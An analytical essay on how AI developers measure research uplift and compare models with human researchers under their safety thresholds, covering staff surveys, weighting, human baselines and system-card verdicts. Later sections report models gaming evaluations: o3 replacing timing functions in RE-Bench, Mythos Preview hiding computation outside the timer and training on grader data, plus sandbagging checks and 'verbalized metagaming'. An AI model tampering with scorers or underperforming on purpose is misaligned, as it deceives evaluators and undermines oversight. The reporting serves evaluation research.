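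Review time affects any comparison between juniors and seniors, because studies credit a pull request to its author and don't count the time spent reviewing it. Suppose ten juniors each produce four extra pull requests a week, and a senior colleague spends half an hour reviewing each one. The juniors' output rises, but the senior researcher loses 20 hours a week. A split by rank would show that juniors gained and seniors gained little, although the seniors' time made the juniors' gain possible.

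If nobody does the reviews, quality may suffer instead. He and colleagues saw no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, though they consider this a coarse measure. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites less reassuring figures from Faros AI, which collects data from software teams. Among 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

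To separate speed from value, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about both between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while three questions about the value of their work gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. A researcher might, for example, use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week. If the dashboard doesn't matter much to the project, it raises the speed figure a lot but the value figure only slightly.

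Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

*Vibe Coding* says that in Anthropic's internal study, staff reported a large gain and merged pull requests per engineer rose. Microsoft's study of 16,223 of its engineers, cited by He and colleagues, found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most. That figure could overstate AI's effect, because engineers may use AI most when they have the most code to write. Both studies counted the code that staff produced but did not measure its value.

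METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers before individual staff. If a threshold depends on seniority, a company would also need enough replies at each rank, which is difficult when it has only a few dozen senior scientists.

### How little of this concerns AI research

The trials above tested customer support agents and software developers. None gave AI to a random group of AI researchers or compared junior researchers with senior ones. METR's survey included 71 researchers, but it relied on volunteers, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied.

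The nearest large dataset on AI research covers how people check code, not how much they produce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code. People reviewed about 80% of the remaining pull requests and typically a smaller share of those with AI traces, with a median gap of 8.1 points. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. If these contributors delegate the most, they also get the least checking from colleagues, which counts against the idea that experts will both delegate and check. But public repositories leave out most of what leading developers do.

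Research differs from ordinary software work in ways that could change who gains. Its main product is knowledge, and commit counts don't measure whether an experiment was worth running. Research scientists write many short new scripts, while research engineers maintain large systems for training models. If the difference between new and old repositories carries over to research, agents would help scientists more than engineers of the same rank, but this is a guess based on one software company. Senior scientists may also spend so little time coding that doubling their coding speed would make little difference, while better help with choosing experiments could have a large effect. None of the trials measured that kind of help.

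### How the weighting can decide the verdict

Suppose a developer sets an uplift threshold at 1.3 times the output of the baseline year. Its research staff is 30% junior, 50% mid-level and 20% senior. A new model raises juniors' output to 1.5 times its old level, mid-level researchers' to 1.3 times and seniors' to 1.1 times.

Differences like these could come solely from how much of each job is coding. If the model makes coding three times as fast and helps with nothing else, a junior who codes for half the week produces 1.5 times as much, someone who codes for 35% of the week 1.3 times as much, and a senior researcher who codes for 14% of it 1.1 times as much.

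The developer has to combine three numbers into one. It can count each person equally or weight each group by its share of the company's research. Suppose the seniors produce half of the research, the middle group 35% and the juniors 15%.

| | Junior (gain 1.5) | Middle (gain 1.3) | Senior (gain 1.1) | Average gain | Threshold of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by headcount | 30% | 50% | 20% | 1.32 | Met |
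| Weighted by contribution | 15% | 35% | 50% | 1.23 | Not met |

Both rows use the same model, staff and measurements. A third method, taking the median person, gives exactly 1.3 because that person belongs to the middle group.

If agents favour experts, the results reverse. With gains of 1.1 for juniors, 1.3 for the middle group and 1.5 for seniors, the headcount average is 1.28 and misses the threshold, while the contribution average is 1.37 and meets it. If gains are nearly equal across ranks, the choice of weights makes little difference. With the estimates from He and colleagues for individual contributors, senior engineers and staff engineers, both averages are about 1.4.

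The same problem appears in real data. Averaging the four activity groups of Demirer and colleagues equally gives a gain from interactive agents of about 118%. Weighting them by the commits they made before gives about 70%. For the agents that work unattended, the two figures are roughly 41% and 11%. In a footnote, they illustrate the effect with two developers, one who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and one who goes from 100 to 110. The average of their percentage gains is 55%, but their combined output rises from 101 to 112, or about 11%. (The footnote gives 5%, apparently because it divides the average gain by the combined output.)

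Weighting by contribution is better for a threshold about the pace of research, because a gain affects that pace only as far as it adds to the company's output. But the company would have to estimate those contributions, and small errors could change the result. In the example, if juniors do 30% of the research not done by seniors and the middle group does 70%, the model misses the threshold when seniors account for more than about 23% of the total. Headcount is better for a threshold about human oversight, because each researcher who hands work to a model leaves one fewer person reading it, whatever their rank.

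If a staff survey counts every reply equally, it weights researchers by headcount, even if nobody chose that weighting. OpenAI's definition of the High level doesn't specify how to average across researchers who gain different amounts, so whoever runs the assessment can choose the weights after seeing the results.

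## Recruiting and scoring the human comparison group

To test a replacement threshold, an assessor needs the kind of people the threshold specifies to do the same tasks as the model. Their measured performance is the human baseline. A framework might say "entry-level" or "expert", but the baseline depends on who took part, how many hours and which tools they had, and the rule used to turn their results into one number. Chan and colleagues ask evaluators to state the participants' skill level in any such comparison, because the gap between people and model varies with it.

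### Whom to recruit

RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts in machine learning on seven engineering tasks, each rated at eight hours. Each task comes with partly written code, limited computing power and a goal, such as making a training script run faster without changing the model it produces. On most tasks, an agent can check its score as it works.

Amazon has used these tasks without a human score to compare against. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes in words how the model handled three of them. Amazon also sent transcripts of six tasks to METR, which re-scored the submissions by hand and found that each one either didn't work or fell well short of a reference solution. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) also describes runs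 in words, and METR judged that model mainly from transcripts and scores on standard benchmarks.

Amazon could have used the RE-Bench experts to define the unspecified "human researchers" in its threshold. Leaving them out made little difference for these two models. When Nova 2.0 Lite had to repair a damaged language model, for example, it copied in weights from a smaller model and failed because the dimensions didn't match. Grading that attempt doesn't require a group of experts. But once a model's submissions work, a reference solution can't show whether a junior researcher would have done better.

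*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests agents on replicating 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. Starace and colleagues wrote the marking scheme of 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements with the papers' own authors. Their human group was eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning and had passed a CV screen and a technical test. Each person worked on the papers they felt most confident about replicating, which probably raised their scores. In the safety frameworks' terms, these people resemble applicants for a first research job, but Starace and colleagues call the best of three attempts an "expert" score.

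METR hired professionals to find out how long its tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that the professionals worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years of relevant experience on average. Although that experience makes them mid-career, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks its measurements, compares them to a new hire or a freelancer because they start each task with little knowledge of the project.

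When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of changes to METR's own code, contractors who lacked that knowledge took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. An assessor who recruits contractors to stand in for a company's mid-career engineers may therefore be measuring how such an engineer performs in the first week on the job.

### Hours and tools

The length of a test can determine whether people or AI score higher. On PaperBench, OpenAI's o1 model led at first but barely improved after the first hour. People's scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1's after 24 hours. After 48 hours they had reached 41.4% on three papers, against 26.6% for o1. A test stopped in the first few hours would have shown o1 outperforming people with PhD training.

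Even "48 hours" needs a definition. The participants worked part-time over four weeks and logged their hours, and Starace and colleagues included time when experiments ran unattended, some of which the participants presumably spent asleep. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. If a framework limits cost, as Anthropic's does, it would make more sense to give agents and people the same budget than the same hours.

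Starace and colleagues let their participants use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the 41.4% is the score of people using the AI tools of early 2025. The human score would probably rise if the exercise were repeated with today's coding agents, and much of the rise would come from the agents.

Chan and colleagues propose testing people alone, the model alone, and people working with the model under fixed rules. If the model alone does best, that suggests more of the research could be automated. If people with the model do best, people still add something, though what they add depends on the rules. A better joint score means that human checking helps if people mostly check the model's work, but it doesn't measure oversight if people and the model split the tasks and never interact.

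It is becoming hard to recruit people to work without AI, as METR found when developers declined to do half their work without it. Chan and colleagues point out that human results are harder to reproduce than a model's, so comparisons from different years may differ because the people were different.

### Failures, dropouts and cheating

METR had 558 human attempts at its longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded. It sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times only, an average that gives less weight to very long times. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 2 hours and 8 hours, and the other two give up after 10 hours. METR's rule makes this a 4-hour task. Counting the two who gave up as 10 hours each would make it about 6.3 hours, and a model that completed it would get credit for a longer task.

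Leaving out the failures therefore makes models look somewhat less capable. Timing people who don't know the project makes them look more capable, and nobody has shown that the two effects cancel out.

PaperBench instead had three people try each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt continued. This saves money, but it drops anyone who spends the first week reading carefully and would have done well in the third week. One paper's attempt ended at 24 hours, so Starace and colleagues left that paper out of the 48-hour comparison.

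Another problem is that models sometimes cheat. OpenAI reported in its 2025 system card for the o3 model that METR had caught o3 tampering with the scoring program in 5 of 24 attempts at one RE-Bench task. In some cases o3 replaced the timing functions so that its code appeared to run implausibly fast. METR scored such attempts zero. That is a reasonable penalty for cheating, but it doesn't show whether o3 could have done the task honestly. An assessor who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should also rerun those attempts with the loophole closed.

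### Median, average or best

Suppose an assessor recruits twelve people for an eight-hour task scored from 0 to 100. Two give up after three hours. The other ten score 8, 15, 22, 30, 36, 40, 48, 61, 90 and 100. A model tries the task several times and averages 42.

| Rule for the human score | Human score | Model at 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the ten who finished | 38 | Passes |
| Average of the ten who finished | 45 | Fails |
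| Average of all twelve, with dropouts as zero | 37.5 | Passes |
| Best of three people, picked at random from the ten | About 74, on average | Fails |
| Best of the ten | 100 | Fails |

The model scores higher than six of the ten people but far below the best. Whether it passes against the average depends on how the assessor counts the two who left, so the assessor should decide that before anyone starts.

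The right scoring rule depends on the threshold. To find out whether a model can do a typical new hire's job, an assessor should recruit new hires and use their median score, which one brilliant participant can't shift much. For Anthropic's test of replacing its entire research staff, the median would be far too low, because the staff includes its strongest members. OpenAI's threshold of a "superhuman" scientist requires a comparison with the best human, but the best score depends on how many people take part. Here the best score among three people averages 74, and the best among ten is 100. With a hundred people it would probably be higher, if the scale allowed it. Any report that a model is "better than the best human" should therefore include the number of people tested.

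PaperBench compared the best score among three people with o1's average over repeated runs, which favours the people. If the model in the example scored 30, 42 and 54 on three runs, its best score would beat the human average of 45 but still be lower than the best score among the three people.

Extra attempts are cheap for a model. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour run of o1 on one paper cost $400, so six runs cost as much as 48 hours of a person's time at $50 an hour. Taking the best of the six is fair if the best one can be identified automatically, but in research it usually can't.

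METR's pass mark for RE-Bench is the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. A few very high scores can raise this average above what most people reach. In the example, only four of the ten people reach the average of 45. A model that reached it in half its attempts would have a success rate that sounds mediocre, but is higher than the people's 40%.

Comparing scores that were graded differently can also mislead. PaperBench has a cheaper version that grades only whether the code looks correct, without running it. o1's 43.4% on that version is higher than the PhDs' 41.4% on the full one, but the two scores measure different things.

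Newer agents score much higher on the full version. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's coding agent Codex, scored about 57% on one of the 20 papers, and a system called AiScientist scored 61%. These scores don't measure how much agents now beat people, because the human score is an average over three papers.

### Measuring people in hours

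Time horizons avoid the choice between median and best by describing tasks in hours of skilled work. Those hours have to be measured, though, and METR mostly hasn't measured them for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 in January, 31 of the tasks were eight hours or longer. It had measured human times for only five of those, and the other 26 have estimated times.

Measurements of the newest models depend heavily on these estimates. In January METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729 minutes, the top of which is above eight hours. In March it corrected an error in its calculations. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

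Measuring people on longer tasks would be slow and expensive. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, so five attempts at a single month-long task would take about 835 hours, a third of the 2,529 hours that all their human attempts took. At METR's past success rate, only two or three of the five would produce a usable time.

Anthropic has its own test measured in hours, which asks a model to make AI training code run faster. A skilled human needs 4 to 8 hours to make the code four times as fast. The comparison is easy to understand, but it covers only one level of performance. If a model makes the code 16 times as fast, a person would need 8 to 16 hours to match it, assuming every doubling takes equally long. But later doublings are usually harder, so it could take weeks, or be more than any person would manage. Readers can tell from the human figure that the model has done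 more than a day's skilled work, but not how much more.

The time people need to match a model's result doesn't show which kind of researcher the model resembles. A senior engineer and a new hire might both need about six hours for the fourfold speed-up, and differ mainly in whether they would have noticed that the training code was worth speeding up.

### Why short tasks make a model look senior

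Whoever writes a test task has already done much of a senior researcher's job by choosing a problem worth solving, checking that it can be solved in the time, removing distractions and deciding what counts as success. New hires and veterans differ least in the work that remains, which is also the work that suits models best. A model that matches experienced people on such a task has matched them only on the part of their work that fits into a test, so the result does not show that it works at their level.

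AI models can do much better on interview questions than on the work itself. OpenAI built a test from its interview question bank for research engineers, with 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems. By April 2025, o3 and the smaller o4-mini had near-perfect scores on the coding problems. But when OpenAI tested whether the models could reproduce code changes that its employees had actually made, o3 succeeded only 44% of the time and o4-mini 39%, even though the tasks came with written instructions.

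OpenAI acknowledged that the questions take about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year. Companies use short interviews for people because someone who answers well usually has other skills that the interview doesn't test. A model that answers well may lack those skills, so a perfect score is much weaker evidence of its wider ability.

Contractors' lack of context further inflates the AI's apparent ability. If the gap that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers held for all of METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes of contractor work would take someone who knew the code between 18 and 64 minutes. This conversion is rough because the gap comes from a small and uncontrolled set of code changes. Still, a claim that an AI "does a day's work" could easily refer to work that takes a contractor a day but an employee only an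 hour.

An average can also hide an unusual pattern of strengths. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A junior employee with the same average would probably fail at scattered tasks, and could learn from a colleague how to do them. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when METR scores their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check.

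### Research that needs a judge

Agents have already beaten expert humans at some research tasks where the goal is to improve a score, such as making small language models train faster. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research without such a score. They used the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models take on, and the other concerned how to detect when data has drifted from what a model for tables was built to handle. The original researchers wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the results.

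Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and further credits for computing. The agents did all of the engineering except for one software bug, which the researchers fixed. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

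The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents started with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own first approaches, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents used less than half of their model credits. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have got them rejected without review.

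The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. With scores this low, though, a neutral reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too, and the agents' own automated reviewer didn't accept a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. Bias would matter more for a borderline paper. The sample was also only two papers, but another run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had similar results. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

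It is less clear which human researchers the agents fell short of. Acceptance at a top conference is an unreliable standard. When NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Comparing the agents' work with the original papers is also uneven, because those papers took months and nobody gave a person the same question, six days and the same budget. A first-year PhD student might well have failed under those conditions too.

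The study is therefore good evidence that these agents couldn't replace researchers who publish at NeurIPS. It is weaker evidence about whether they could replace an entry-level researcher, who would rarely have to answer a whole research question alone. Much of what the agents did well is routine work for a new hire. They also ignored the page limit and cut exploration short, which would count against a new hire too, though a supervisor would probably have caught both problems early.

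How much this failure matters also depends on what kind of research AI companies do. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it is open-ended and how much is steady improvement on a known measure. If most of it is steady improvement, the scored benchmarks are closer to the real job than the NeurIPS questions are.

An assessor could make the comparison fairer by giving several new researchers the same questions, time and budget as the agents, and asking the original authors to grade all the papers without knowing who wrote which. The new researchers would have to work without AI agents, or the assessor would be comparing agents with other agents.

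## How developers judged their 2025 and 2026 models

Anthropic and OpenAI have had to decide, for one model after another, whether it matched the human researcher described in their thresholds. They explain their verdicts mostly in system cards, the documents developers publish with a model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's evidence shifted from automated tests to staff opinion because its models began to pass the tests while the company still judged them unable to do the researcher's job.

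### The entry-level researcher, from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and concluded that it fell short of an entry-level researcher. The company had designed its tests to rule out that level of ability, so a clear failure was conclusive, but a pass was only weak evidence that a model had reached it.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.5 (*System Card*, 2025) and, three months later, about Opus 4.6. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of a later card, lists the results of both models and their successor, Claude Mythos Preview, on five research tests.

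| Test | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best speed-up of a kernel, a small program that does the heavy computing | 252 times | 190 times | 399 times |
| Error in forecasting a time series (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Average speed-up of code that trains a language model | 17 times | 34 times | 52 times |
| Highest score in training a simulated four-legged robot | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 |
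| Pass rate of a compiler, a program that translates code | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5 on three of the five tests, though two of those gaps are small. Anthropic set the pass mark for the kernel test at a 100-fold speed-up and equated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. All three models passed. Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speed-up when Anthropic gave it an experimental scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and retry. Changing the scaffold therefore affected the score more than switching models did. Once models pass a test like this, it can't show whether they are ready for the job.

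METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the verdict on Opus 4.6 rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, since the model had saturated most of the tests of autonomous work. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in "L4", a staff grade that here means an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to scaffolding or tools. Anthropic concluded that the model could not easily automate that job.

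The question was more generous to the model than the policy was. It allowed three months, while the policy asked what a model could do already. That makes sense for a company that wants to rule something out, because "not even in three months" is stronger evidence than "not today". As METR reconstructs the argument, if Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate entry-level jobs at Anthropic, then neither it nor any weaker Claude model posed more than a very low risk of automating research of any kind. A mistake in the answers of those 16 people would therefore have affected the whole conclusion. METR's own check also relied partly on general impressions of the model, along with early measurements from a test called MirrorCode.

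A verdict of "not yet" also assumes that the model was trying. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's blog review of the model's system card, reproduces Anthropic's account of how it looked for sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its tests of dangerous abilities, covering two partly trained versions of Opus 4.6, the finished model, and a version trained only to be helpful. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded them for refusals, deliberate errors and low helpfulness, and a researcher read every transcript that got a worrying grade. They found no explicit sandbagging. This is some reassurance, but the check depends on a weaker model noticing when a stronger one holds back, and a model that quietly tried less hard would leave transcripts much like those of a model that made ordinary mistakes.

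### Claude Mythos Preview and the change of reference

By the time Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its policy was to compare models with the whole research staff instead of an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic still asked 18 staff members whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on scaffolding. The summary lists managing its own work on week-long tasks among the model's main weaknesses compared with senior researchers.

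Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to turn those answers into a yes or a no, and the policy didn't specify how many people had to agree. Anthropic had changed the threshold before the card appeared, so the answers can't have caused the change, but the new wording did spare the company a difficult decision. A yes would mainly have obliged Anthropic to write an affirmative case, so the practical stakes were lower than they sound.

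Anthropic found the verdict easy when it compared the model with its whole staff. It wrote that its main reason was everyday experience. Staff had used the model extensively, had looked for work it could take over, and found that "it does not seem close to being able to substitute" for them, especially the more senior ones. The card also gives examples of where the model falls short of human researchers. Anthropic reported that early claims of large research gains from the model "have not held up".

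Everyday use is closer to the real job than any of the five tests, but it is also the evidence that outsiders can check least. Here they couldn't try the model themselves, so they had only Anthropic's examples and its opinion of them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, explains that Anthropic kept the model from the public because it could have given attackers a large supply of unknown security flaws.

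Cheating was another problem with the tests. When Mythos Preview had to speed up training code, it moved all the computation into a function that ran outside the timer, so the timed part did almost nothing. In the forecasting test, it found the data that the grader used and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the final scores. A manager would probably have a serious conversation with a new hire who did either, and any replacement for that new hire would need to produce results that colleagues could trust.

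### Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and the newest verdicts

In June 2026 Anthropic began releasing its strongest model in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos, which is for a small group of trusted partners, omits those safeguards. The underlying model is the same, so any judgment of its research ability applies to both.

Anthropic has reached similar conclusions since then. In September, it wrote that Mythos 5.1 "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put that model's research ability at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1 and described it as "far from substituting" for the company's staff. Anthropic added that external testing was consistent with this. Opus 5.5 improves on Claude Opus 5, released in July, in coding and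 long professional tasks, so Opus 5 was presumably also far from replacing the staff. According to Zinner, Anthropic judged on November 9 that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing them either.

Anthropic's choice of reference explains some of this confidence. The company previously had to show that models couldn't do the easiest job in the department, that of an entry-level researcher. Now that the reference is the whole staff, it only has to point to one important thing that senior people do and the model can't.

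The wording also doesn't show whether models are getting closer. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as not close in April and Mythos 5.2 as not close in November, although scores and the company's internal use of its models had risen a great deal by then. If a company gave even a rough estimate of how many of its staff a model could replace, outsiders could see whether the gap was shrinking.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects the latest verdict and accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. He cites METR's estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Both objections are about the speed of research, but a company's research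 can speed up a great deal while it still needs its senior people.

METR and Anthropic seem to agree on whether models could replace those people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. He accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

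### How much a staff survey can show

Anthropic asked its staff two questions about Mythos Preview, and the answers seem to contradict each other. According to gentic.news, the company polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model. Yet only one person in the group of 18 thought it could already do an entry-level job.

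Both could be right, because a model can pass an uplift threshold and fail a replacement one. Even if the poll badly overstated the gain and the model only doubled output instead of quadrupling it, that would equal adding one researcher for every researcher on staff, which is probably more than a mid-career engineering assistant would add. Mythos Preview would then have met OpenAI's threshold for its High level, subject to the difference between the two companies' baselines. But only one of 18 respondents thought it had met Anthropic's old threshold.

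The fourfold figure may also be wrong. The developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how much AI helped them, and nobody has run a similar trial on Anthropic's staff. Redwood Research complained that there was virtually no public information about how Anthropic had run the poll or how seriously people had taken it, and wanted future system cards to include the question itself. It also called the poll roughly the only direct public evidence of how much Anthropic's research had sped up, which makes the missing details more important.

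The small sample is a separate weakness. If the 18 people were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, the share of all researchers who would agree that Mythos Preview could already replace a junior could be between almost zero and about 27%. Four of the 18 gave it a 50% chance, and the corresponding range is about 6% to 48%. A larger poll, such as the one with 130 respondents, would narrow these ranges but wouldn't correct a mistake that most respondents share.

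Counting votes may be the wrong approach. Perhaps the one person who said yes works on a team where juniors mostly run standard experiments, and has watched the model do that for a month. The other 17 might know less about that kind of work. Averaging the answers would then discard the best-informed one, but letting any single yes decide would allow the most excitable employee to determine the company's conclusion. It would be more useful to ask the person who said yes what they had seen.

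The respondents also have an interest in the answer, though it is hard to say whether that interest favors a yes or a no. Answering yes might have brought extra work and scrutiny before a release. But staff who own shares benefit if people think their models are extraordinary, and Anthropic spent the autumn of 2026 preparing to list on the stock market. Some researchers may also be slow to conclude that software can do the job they started in.

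Respondents may also read "entry-level" differently, because the survey on Mythos Preview asked about a research scientist or engineer, and the two jobs are quite different at the junior end. Someone who keeps large training runs going might picture a new engineer who follows a checklist when a machine fails, while someone who studies how models represent ideas might picture a new PhD who has to work out what to measure. "L4" is also ambiguous, because technology companies number their grades differently and a recent hire may have a former employer's L4 in mind. Respondents may also take "replace" to mean "do most of the work of", although Anthropic's 2025 policy required a model to do all of it.

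Mowshowitz makes the broader criticism that Anthropic gathers a lot of data for these assessments and then decides by feel, though he thinks this usually leads to good decisions. He agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next threshold for biological weapons, but he still wanted to know what score would have changed the company's mind. A developer could answer the same question about its survey by publishing the wording, describing the junior employee it has in mind, and saying before the vote what result would count as a pass. It could also limit the survey to people who supervise new hires, since they know best what the job involves.

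### The share of work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic has since tried a measure that doesn't require anyone to imagine a replacement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was below 1% in February and 26% in August.

The share of work that Claude leads can rise gradually, whereas a verdict about the whole staff stays at "no" until the end. But the share doesn't show which employee the model resembles. Claude might lead a quarter of the work because it does everything that juniors used to do, or because it does a small part of everyone's work. The share also depends on whether it counts tasks or hours. If Claude leads mainly short tasks, 26% of the tasks could be 10% of the hours. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings.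 This makes the ratings easy to repeat, but it is unclear whether Claude is a fair judge of how much Claude contributed.

The index also doesn't fit well with the fourfold gain in the staff poll. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and without supervision, researchers would produce about 1.35 times as much as before. A fourfold gain would require it to do 75% of the work this way, but in February, a month before the poll, Claude led less than 1%. Either most of the gain came from work that people still led, with Claude writing code to their instructions, or respondents overestimated the gain. The index doesn't show which explanation is right, though it makes a fourfold gain look high.

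Anthropic has also compared models with people on research taste, a skill usually associated with senior staff. In research sessions, its best model picked a better next step than the human had in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. The comparison covers only the next step within a session. The same account says people are still better at deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach.

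Critics have treated the index as a warning. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin listed the 26% figure and Anthropic's spending on faster AI research among his reasons for asking what kind of company it is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by defending the company's safety record, citing the delay of Mythos and support for California's SB-53, among other things, but did not dispute the figure.

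### OpenAI's mid-career assistant and its "research intern"

OpenAI had little difficulty reaching its early verdicts on self-improvement. In April 2025 it judged that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any category, and this fits the finding that o3 reproduced fewer than half of OpenAI employees' code changes. In February 2026 the GPT-5.3-Codex system card placed the model below High for self-improvement, although it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

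OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, but for cybersecurity. Skill at breaking into networks doesn't necessarily help much with research, so the rating doesn't show whether Astra gives each researcher as much help as a mid-career engineer would. Tests may be less informative about this than they once were. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. Such a model may score differently in a test than it performs at work. The outside evaluator METR measured the time horizon of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026 and described the figures as not robust.

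On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern "according to our measurements". Sam Altman, its chief executive, had set this goal in October 2025. The intern does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

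Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. It also points out the limits of the definition, under which a person has to define the task and steer the system, and the work lasts days instead of months. In its view, most of the evidence is about spending. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

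OpenAI published figures on how often agents succeed. The Rundown AI reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, and that the success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. For example, if 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, a chart that leaves out the uncertain ones shows a success rate of 71%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. If more than half of the 50 successes needed human intervention, fewer than 25 of the 100 tasks clearly succeeded without it.

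A model can need help and still qualify as an intern, because human interns often interrupt their supervisors and OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. Judging the claim would require knowing how often a good human intern needs help with the same tasks and how long each interruption takes. OpenAI would be well placed to collect this data because it has employed interns.

Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, came close to making the comparison when he told The Information in July 2026 that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Such a choice is a better test than a general opinion of the model because the speaker has to consider what he would give up. But this is one employee's remark to a reporter, and "most tasks" leaves out other things companies want from interns, such as a chance to assess them for later hiring.

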